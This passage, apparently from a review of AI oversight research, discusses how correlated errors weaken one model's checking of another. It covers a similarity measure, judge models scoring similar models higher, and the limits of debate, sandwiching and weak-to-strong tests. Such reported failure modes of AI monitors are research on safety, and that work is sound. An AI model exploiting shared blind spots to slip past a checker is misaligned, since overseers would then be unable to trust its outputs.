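A second model is of little use as a checker if it gets the same cases wrong as the first. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are. Their measure extends an older one:

*k* = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

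Here two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they should agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions. If they actually agree on 91%, *k* is 0.5, halfway between independent errors and complete agreement. Goel and colleagues' version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes each model's confidence into account.

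They then had nine models mark other models' answers without an answer key. The markers gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Much of this is because accurate models tend to resemble each other, but the link remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct, compared with 67% for one of Meta's Llama models. But the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, getting 51% right to the smaller Qwen model's 41%.

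More capable models also tended to make more similar mistakes. This fits Kohli's finding that the votes of nine language models were worth little more than two independent votes. A developer can partly counter this by choosing a checker whose past mistakes differ from those of the model it checks. Strong models in the study also gained more from training on a weaker model's labels when the two models were less alike. But if all the best models are becoming more alike, a checker that is different enough may be less accurate.

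Evidence from outside the models avoids some of this trade-off. A genuine quotation or the result of running a program is the same whichever model supplies it, although the models may still miss the same relevant passages or tests.

### Tests with known answers

Most of these experiments used questions with known answers so that researchers could score the judges. This makes some of the tasks easier than the ones where oversight would matter most. In the debate experiments, one of the two options was always correct, so one debater always argued for it when the software assigned the answers. On an open question, both debaters could defend wrong answers, especially if they are copies of the same model and make the same mistakes.

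A strong model's knowledge may also be easier to draw out on tasks that people can already do well. Burns and colleagues point out that their models had learned from text by people who could do the tasks they were tested on. A superhuman model's best knowledge may not appear in any such text, so weak labels might be less effective at drawing it out.

Sandwiching is also limited because it needs experts who are better than the model. Models now outscore specialists on tests such as GPQA, so fewer tasks have experts who can judge the result. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies sandwiching to people who describe the software they want in ordinary language and leave the programming to a model. This is closer to everyday use than a multiple-choice test, and the person's own wishes help define a good result. But success still depends on how close non-experts come to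 what experts would achieve.

Researchers could test these methods on questions that current experts cannot answer. People would judge forecasts or predicted laboratory results with a model's help, and researchers would score those judgements once the outcome is known.
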